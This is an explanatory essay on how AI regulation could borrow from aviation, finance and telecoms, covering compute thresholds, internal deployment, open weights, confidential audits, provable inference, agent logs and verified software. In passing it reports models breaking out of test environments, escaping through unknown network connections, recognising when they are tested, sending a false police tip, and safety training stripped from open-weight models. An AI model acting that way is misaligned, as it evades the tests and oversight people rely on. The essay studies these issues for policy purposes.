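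Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, and so could eventually provide the causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues say is missing. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which confirmed that the step helped cause the answer. But their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By 2026, researchers could explain some of what happens inside a large model, but a safety certificate would require an explanation that covered everything the model might do, and no explanation did.

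### Thresholds and the speed of change

A rule for airliners with more than 44 seats stays useful for a long time, because the number of seats remains a good guide to how many people on board could die. The computing power used in training is a much less stable guide to what an AI model can do. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched two years later with about 1.2 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold in the American state laws. Within three years, it could be matched with less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

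A fixed threshold can also eventually cover too many models, as the projection for the states' threshold suggests. The EU has a partial remedy for models that fall below the line. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Commission can designate such a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include test results, autonomy and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But this again raises the problem that capabilities are hard to measure reliably.

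*Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) discusses the old requirement that someone carry a flag in front of a car. Bronwyn Howell, an economist of regulation, says the rule addressed the danger of bolting horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. The rule also led pedestrians to watch the flag instead of the car. A compute threshold could have a similar effect if officials and customers came to assume that every model below it was safe.

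### Rare disasters and frequent accidents

Howell also observes that Stanford researchers counted only 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI. The count is some evidence about everyday harms, although many must have gone unreported. It is very weak evidence about disasters. If the chance of a disaster were the same every year, ten years without one would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk as high as 26%.

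Aviation gets round this problem by studying near misses, and some AI incidents may be useful in the same way. A model that breaks out of a test environment to find answers does some of what a much more dangerous model might do. According to Help Net Security, AISI found that information from past incidents helped it assess new models, but called detecting failures that no earlier model had shown an "urgent and open technical question".

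Nuclear power may be a closer precedent than aviation here, and Kierans and colleagues use it as one. They draw on research into the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that Japan's nuclear industry had complied with formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable information. They also note that a 1957 American law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, which does nothing to limit the damage. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can yet estimate the risk of a rare disaster from a frontier model as engineers can for a reactor. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can melt down, so they can estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

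### Models in use before release

Any law that applies only once a product reaches the market has difficulty covering internal deployment. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models inside the company for long periods, with broad permissions, where regulators cannot see them. There are no customers to complain, and outside researchers may not know the model exists. A model that helps write its successor's code or design the successor's tests could also pass on a fault before anyone outside the company has examined either model.

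Aviation law regulates aircraft before they go on sale. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before it can fly, and the FAA restricts test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. The obvious counterpart for AI would be a rule requiring developers to isolate an untested model from the internet and from important systems. But a breach of that rule would be harder to notice than a prototype taking off, which anyone near the airfield can see. A model can get out through a network connection that its developer may not know about, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

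An inspector would therefore need the developer to report that a model exists, where it is running and what it is allowed to do. California's confidential summaries of internal use give officials a partial view, but companies write the summaries themselves, and a developer could train a model and start using it between one summary and the next.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Howell points out that product-safety rules usually assume that one company controls the supply chain. A drug maker has contracts with its distributors and can limit who sells its product and how. The developer of an open-weight model can test it and publish the results, but does not control what other people build with it.

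Users can also change the model itself. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from an open-weight Meta model for less than $200. A test of the original would not have predicted how the altered version behaved. Evaluators of open-weight models should therefore try to remove the safeguards before judging how dangerous a model is, and they should do this before release, while the developer can still hold the model back.

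Open weights also help oversight, because anybody can repeat a published test on exactly the same version of a model or study its internal workings without asking the developer's permission. A regulator could preserve this benefit by restricting only the few models whose abilities would be too dangerous to release irreversibly.

Restrictions on the leading closed models may delay the spread of their capabilities by only a few months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to repair flaws, but the restrictions do not provide lasting control.

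In the older industries, governments influence foreign companies by controlling access to domestic markets. Under a 1944 treaty, countries generally recognise one another's aircraft certificates if these meet common minimum standards, and they can refuse entry to aircraft that do not comply. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges unless inspectors could examine their auditors' work, and China granted access in 2022. But people can download and use an AI model even if its developer has no access to their country's market. Controlling market access still gives governments influence over foreign developers that sell to businesses, which is why the proposals for an AI self-regulatory organisation rely on it.

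### A handful of developers

Frontier AI has only a few developers, as some other regulated industries have had. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and AT&T once ran most of the American telephone network. But aviation also has many airlines and a very large number of flights, so regulators can compare how the same aircraft performs under different operators.

Having few developers makes it harder to find out whether a rule works. The Gujarat experiment had 473 factories. If a regulator randomly assigned two of five AI developers to a new rule and kept three under the old one, there would be only ten possible groupings. Even if the new rule had no effect, the two developers under it would have the two best safety records one time in ten. Models and test results are more numerous, so a regulator could learn more by randomising, for example, which models receive a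 second evaluation or which test results an outsider repeats.

The table compares the conditions on which the older systems rely.

| Condition | Aviation | Securities | Telecommunications | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests predict later behaviour | Largely, through physics; less so for software and pilots' reactions | Little need, because auditors mainly check past transactions | Yes for electrical harm, no for fraud | Only where tests resemble use and the model behaves the same when tested |
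| Thresholds and technical rules stay relevant | Often for decades | Mostly, with regular changes to accounting standards | For years, until new technology needs waivers | Compute thresholds can become outdated within two or three years |
| Small failures give warning of large ones | Often, through near misses | Sometimes, though fraud can stay hidden | Usually, because most equipment faults are local | Partly, but new kinds of failure may give no warning |
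| Regulators can see the product before it causes harm | Yes, since test flights need permission | Yes, through filings before a public sale | Yes, through registration before connection | Not reliably during internal deployment |
| Someone can stop or repair a faulty product | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Partly, by halting sales or trading | Yes, by disconnecting the equipment | Yes for closed models, no for copies of open weights |
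| Foreign suppliers need access that a government controls | Yes, to airports and airspace | Yes, to exchanges and investors | Yes, to the national network | For commercial services, but not for downloaded models |
| There are enough cases to compare | Few manufacturers, but many airlines and flights | Thousands of companies | Once a single dominant company, but many devices | About five frontier developers, but many models and tests |

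## The argument that less regulation needs more engineering

Engineers could supply some of what AI regulation lacks, such as better tests and logs that outsiders can read. Some people go further and argue that light regulation needs more engineering than strict regulation, because a government that does not dictate what developers do has to observe the results instead. That takes measurement tools, many of which are missing or expensive for AI, so a government that wants lighter rules has to build more of them first.

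### Who holds each step

In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues for observing results. Ball imagines a doctor who wonders whether using an AI model for diagnosis could lead to a malpractice suit. Good evaluations would help the doctor, unlike a law against using AI irresponsibly, because they show which models are suitable for which kinds of diagnosis.

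Jacob Steinhardt argues in his essay on technology and governance that voters and politicians already want to regulate AI, but lack the measurements and cheap tests they would need to do it well.

The evidence that instruments are missing comes mainly from *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which compares policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. The EU and the US wanted developers to report very large models, but nobody could verify whether a company was training one. The EU required evaluations based on standard protocols, but for many risks no evaluation existed. It also wanted developers to reduce bias in their data, although researchers had no agreed technical definition of fairness. Research that builds tools for making and enforcing AI rules is now called technical AI governance.

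Ball comes closest to concluding that less regulation needs more engineering. In *What is AI, and How Do We Govern It?*, a lecture published on Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that governments build public goods such as online identity systems, evaluations and technical standards, and thinks this is probably harder than regulating. Ball cites electricity as a precedent because governments helped build the network but did not legislate a maximum brightness for light bulbs. This account leaves out a lot of prescriptive law. American insurers and engineers published a national code for electrical wiring in 1897, many cities made it compulsory, and state commissions set the price of power.

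Winter and Bullock add that a government has to start before it knows which rules it will need, because hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years. They would put most of the cost on taxpayers and very little on developers. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months.

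### Methane leaks and fuel economy

Steinhardt's example of methane shows how measurement can make a rule possible. A regulator who can measure a leak can limit it without telling the company which valve to install. Oil and gas companies used to estimate most of their leaks from standard figures for each type of equipment. But methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, so a satellite can find a leak by measuring how much of that light is missing from reflected sunlight. Satellites can now trace a large leak to one site and its operator, and Steinhardt reports that operators repair major leaks within days of detection. Steinhardt also credits satellite imaging with leading the EU to set methane standards for imported fuel.

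The fuel-economy test runs a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers in the floor that resist the wheels as the road and air would. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so two laboratories can test the same car and get nearly the same result. Congress relied on this consistency when it set average fuel-economy standards in 1975.

However, Congress passed the law because of the 1973 oil embargo, not because of the machine, which engineers already used for exhaust tests. The law also fixed the test procedure. Federal standards for cars still depend on the 1975 version or an equivalent, although the figures on a new car's window sticker now account for faster driving, cold weather and air conditioning. An AI test written into a statute would probably go out of date much sooner.

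### Repeatable tests and agent transcripts

An evaluation suite is reproducible if another team can run it on the same model and get a similar result. To be reproducible, it has to specify the tasks, the software the model may use, the number of attempts, the time allowed for reasoning and the scoring method. If it leaves any of these open, a developer can change a model's score without changing the model. Developers are expected to evaluate their models under both European and Californian law, but Steinhardt notes that they largely decide how.

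By 2026 the best test suites covered programming and hacking, where a computer can check whether the model succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute could run eight models through the same 100 simulated hacking challenges. Tests for deception and flattery of users are less developed, and any suite loses value if models can detect that they are being tested.

Better models also make some tests more expensive. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need, and it pays people to do the tasks so that it can time them. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks, each a week's work, and three people attempt each one. The timing alone would take 6,000 hours of skilled labour, or about three years' work for one person, before anybody tests a model.

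The record of an agent's work on one long task can fill hundreds of pages. Transluce's tool Docent uses AI models to analyse such records so people do not have to read them all. Steinhardt expects the cost to fall with experience, as it did for solar panels. AI tools for reading transcripts are more developed than most of the others, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts in 2026 would have been impossible without them. But nobody knows how many incidents such a search misses. Steinhardt also notes that most customers want checks for offensive or false answers, so the market may not pay for tools that look for deception.

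### Auditing a model without seeing its weights

Developers are reluctant to give an auditor their model weights, and an auditor may not want to show a developer the test questions. Confidential auditing is meant to keep both secret. One method uses a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read them.

The developer and the auditor first inspect the testing program. The processor then loads it and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. If the statement is correct, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. The program runs the test, releases the agreed scores and erases everything else. Both sides also have to limit how much the program can release, or an auditor could hide pieces of the weights in the results.

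Companies can already buy AI chips with this feature, but the protection is weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. In an audit, the developer usually controls the computers, so an auditor who does not trust the developer may need to use a guarded data centre run by someone else.

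A separate problem is that a company might let an auditor test one model and then serve its customers another. Cryptography can help with this. Anthropic and outside collaborators built a prototype called FlashProve that can prove which model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a file that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to any reply, and a customer or auditor can check the proof against the commitment.

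Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a test of FlashProve on an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a reply of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much processor capacity as producing the replies normally, so proving every reply would be extremely expensive.

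Random checks would take much less computing time. If a company secretly answered 1% of requests with a different model, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would have about a 95% chance of catching it. At the speed FlashProve reached in tests, 300 proofs of that length would take one processor about 47 minutes. The company would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones the auditor would pick.

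FlashProve is still a prototype. Its designers do not promise that the paper, the mathematical proofs and the running code all describe exactly the same system. Even a perfect version would show only which model produced an answer, not whether that model is safe.

### Replacing a rule on human approval

A rule might require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes on an outside website. To comply, a company would have to build little more than an approval button and a record of who pressed it, but it would need many people to give the approvals. If its agents took 10,000 actions a day and each approval took ten seconds, the company would need about 28 hours of staff time a day.

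A lighter system might combine four things, most of which appear in some form in Ball's proposals.

| Part | What it does | What exists in 2026 | What somebody still has to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Shows a website which company is responsible for an agent | Some agents sign their requests | A register that injured people can search, and a policy for unsigned requests |
| Logs | Show what the agent did and on whose instructions | Companies' own records | A shared format, protection against tampering, and a way for investigators to get access |
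| Incident reports | Warn regulators and other companies | Legal duties that cover mainly grave incidents | A lower threshold, a contact point for websites, and staff to read the reports |
| Liability | Makes somebody pay for the harm | Ordinary courts | Rules for dividing blame, and a cheap way to settle small claims |

Some of these parts are easy to build. For example, software can protect a log against tampering by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to change every later code. If the company gives the latest code to an outsider every day, it cannot secretly rewrite entries from earlier days, although it could still leave an action out when first recording the log.

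Liability is harder to assign. Ball would presume users responsible for misuse unless they can show the model misbehaved in a way they could not reasonably have anticipated. Hyperdimensional also suggests automated tribunals for small claims, which could order developers to pay modest damages when their agents fail. Both ideas depend on reliable logs. Ball calls the need for new agent protocols speculative and suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded much of the early internet, study them.

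Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police is a useful test of the lighter system. The police could have used a signature to find out whom to contact, and a log would have shown what instructions the model had received. But the tip went to spam, so nobody at the department would have had a reason to check the signature. A person who had to approve the form would probably have stopped it.

The lighter system needs more engineering in this example, but it is also less safe for some actions, because approval can prevent harm while liability only compensates for it. To be as safe as the strict rule for actions such as sending money or deleting files, it would need firm limits on what an agent can do and software that reliably recognises dangerous requests.

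The strict rule also needs more engineering than it appears to. People who approve thousands of actions a day soon stop reading them, so a regulator would have to test whether they still notice a harmful one. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons to check that screeners are paying attention. Someone would have to build an equivalent for AI agents.

### Strict rules need instruments too

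Like the approval rule, some of the strictest proposals for AI would need the most measurement. A government that banned training above a certain size would have to detect secret training, and Reuel and colleagues describe proposals for chips that report or limit their own calculations. The draft SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but they could enforce a limit only if they could measure that growth. China requires recommendation systems to promote "mainstream values", although no technique makes a system do so all the time.

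Some light rules, by contrast, need few instruments. An official can check whether a developer has published a safety framework by looking at its website. How much engineering a rule needs therefore depends mostly on how hard the relevant facts are to observe. Performance-based rules for AI need a lot of engineering because results such as "does not help anyone make a weapon" are hard to observe.

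A weaker version of the argument still holds. Enforcing a performance-based rule requires measuring performance. A government that lacks the instruments to do so may choose prescriptive rules simply because inspectors can enforce them, even without knowing whether they make anyone safer.

Better instruments may also lead to more regulation. Measurement made new legal limits possible for methane and fuel economy. In 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to AI models partly because of evidence that they could find serious software flaws by themselves. Winter and Bullock accept that a government with more capacity might regulate too early or abuse its powers, and they rely on elected officials to prevent this. They also argue that a well-informed government can respond less harshly in an emergency. In June, for example, officials with their own test results might have ordered something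 narrower than the sudden cut-off of all foreign users of Mythos and Fable.

### Who pays, and who decides what is acceptable

Tools still need funding after they are built, because evaluators must replace test questions that leak into training data, and engineers may have to adapt a proof system when developers change how their models work. Governments also struggle to hire people who can do this work. Reuel and colleagues cite an American survey in which fewer than 1% of new PhDs in AI took government jobs, while more than 65% went to private companies.

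Political support can disappear too. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* warns against keeping all the expertise in the executive branch, since President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's order on AI in his first week back in office. It proposes putting more of the capacity into statute and spreading it out. Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice from the 1970s until 1995, and fund experts to help state attorneys general. This would make the capacity harder to abolish but would spread a small number of experts more thinly.

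No instrument can settle how much risk is acceptable. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Séb Krier about a very ambitious substitute for regulation, shows why. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time and money. AI agents might reduce both. For example, a delivery truck's agent could offer to pay the residents of a street for the fumes, or choose another route if their price was too high.

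Krier acknowledges that such a system would need a great deal of infrastructure. Someone would also have to decide who starts with which right. The truck's operator must pay residents if they have a right to clean air, but they must pay the operator to keep the truck away if it has a right to pass. A poor family might accept fumes because it needs the money. Krier calls the initial assignment of rights a constitutional choice rather than a technicality, and leaves it to democratic politics. Krier also excludes catastrophic risks from bargaining, because a person who wants to release a virus will not be bought off. Krier expects the state to forbid such acts outright.

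### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Measurement does little good if nobody can act on the results. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to find security flaws in their software. Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model. By 2 November the company had counted 37,966 possible flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public list marked only 217 of them as fixed. Since early September the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15.

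These figures make the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked them against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws repaired by maintainers, the people who look after the software. Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 flaws, so they had repaired about one in eight. The public figures also leave out repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which Cornelißen thinks helps explain its harsh tone.

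The gap is still large because human review has not kept up. Anthropic wants a person to check each finding before reporting it, but by October its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, leaving the maintainers to check them.

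The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that has found 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80% of those flaws. Cornelißen credits this repair rate to checking every finding and sending evidence with it, which also limits how many flaws the search can report.

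AI regulators could face the same problem. If automated tests found 1,000 ways around a model's safeguards, the model would be no safer until its developer fixed the safeguards, and anyone who stole the list could use it. A budget for better tests should therefore also pay for people to sort the results and make sure developers act on them.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Checking software may come to take much less work. Programmers often use fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz testing can't try every possible input, but a mathematical proof can cover them all at once. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to finish.

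Writing such proofs used to be slow. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into exact mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not fail under stated conditions. Claude also found flaws that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one that appeared only when the input reached about 64 megabytes. It repaired flaws and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

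People can trust the proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program, Rocq, checked them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gave this as a reason to expect AI to make verification common. An AI model may write nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Few tools for AI oversight have such a checker. When one model grades another's answers, for example, no simple program can tell whether the grade is right.

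The savings are hard to estimate. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that its method was 350 times as fast as manual verification. At that rate, 20 person-years of work would take about three weeks. But Theorem measured the speed on a narrower task, translating material between two proof languages, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from another company that sells verification, argues that proofs that take little work could end the race to repair one flaw after another.

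A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors, in a simulated version of Linux. Software underneath a verified program can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzz testing a verified data-compression program and finding a memory error in the system that ran it.

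Proofs of this kind cannot yet show that a large AI model will behave well, partly because nobody has written an exact mathematical definition of deception. But the software around a model is ordinary code, so engineers could try to prove that an agent cannot spend more than $100 without permission or delete its own log. Such proofs would make a lighter system of rules for agents cheaper and more reliable.

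### Duties that start when compliance is cheap

If AI makes checking cheaper, legislators could wait for the savings before imposing a duty. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", clauses that bring a rule into force only when an AI tool can do most of the work of complying with it. Its two authors, who mostly disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, expect AI to get better at testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports, but not at guarding a building or shortening a compulsory waiting period.

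Their example is a law that would fine people for exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a dangerous pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that a suitable testing tool existed. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per test.

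Steinhardt's history of milk follows a similar order. Subsidised depots first showed that people would buy pasteurised milk, private investment then lowered the cost, and pasteurisation later became compulsory. The EU reached a similar result by accident when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI because the technical standards were late. With a trigger, companies would know in advance what condition would bring the rules into force.

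The obvious danger is that a harmful model arrives before the tool does. The paper acknowledges this, and also that officials would struggle to measure how much a tool saves.

The example's accuracy requirement would lengthen the delay. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a tester would need about 300 models known to be dangerous, and the tool would have to catch them all. Nobody has 300 such models, and it would be reckless to build them. The rule might therefore never take effect for the risk it was written to address. The companies best able to build the tool might also be the ones the rule would cover, which would give them a reason to go slowly.

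Triggers work better for duties whose results are easy to check, such as keeping logs in a standard format or proving which model gave a reply. For more dangerous abilities, a legislature could set a date on which the duty starts even if no tool has qualified. Until then, it could promise to buy the first tool that works, an incentive the paper also suggests.
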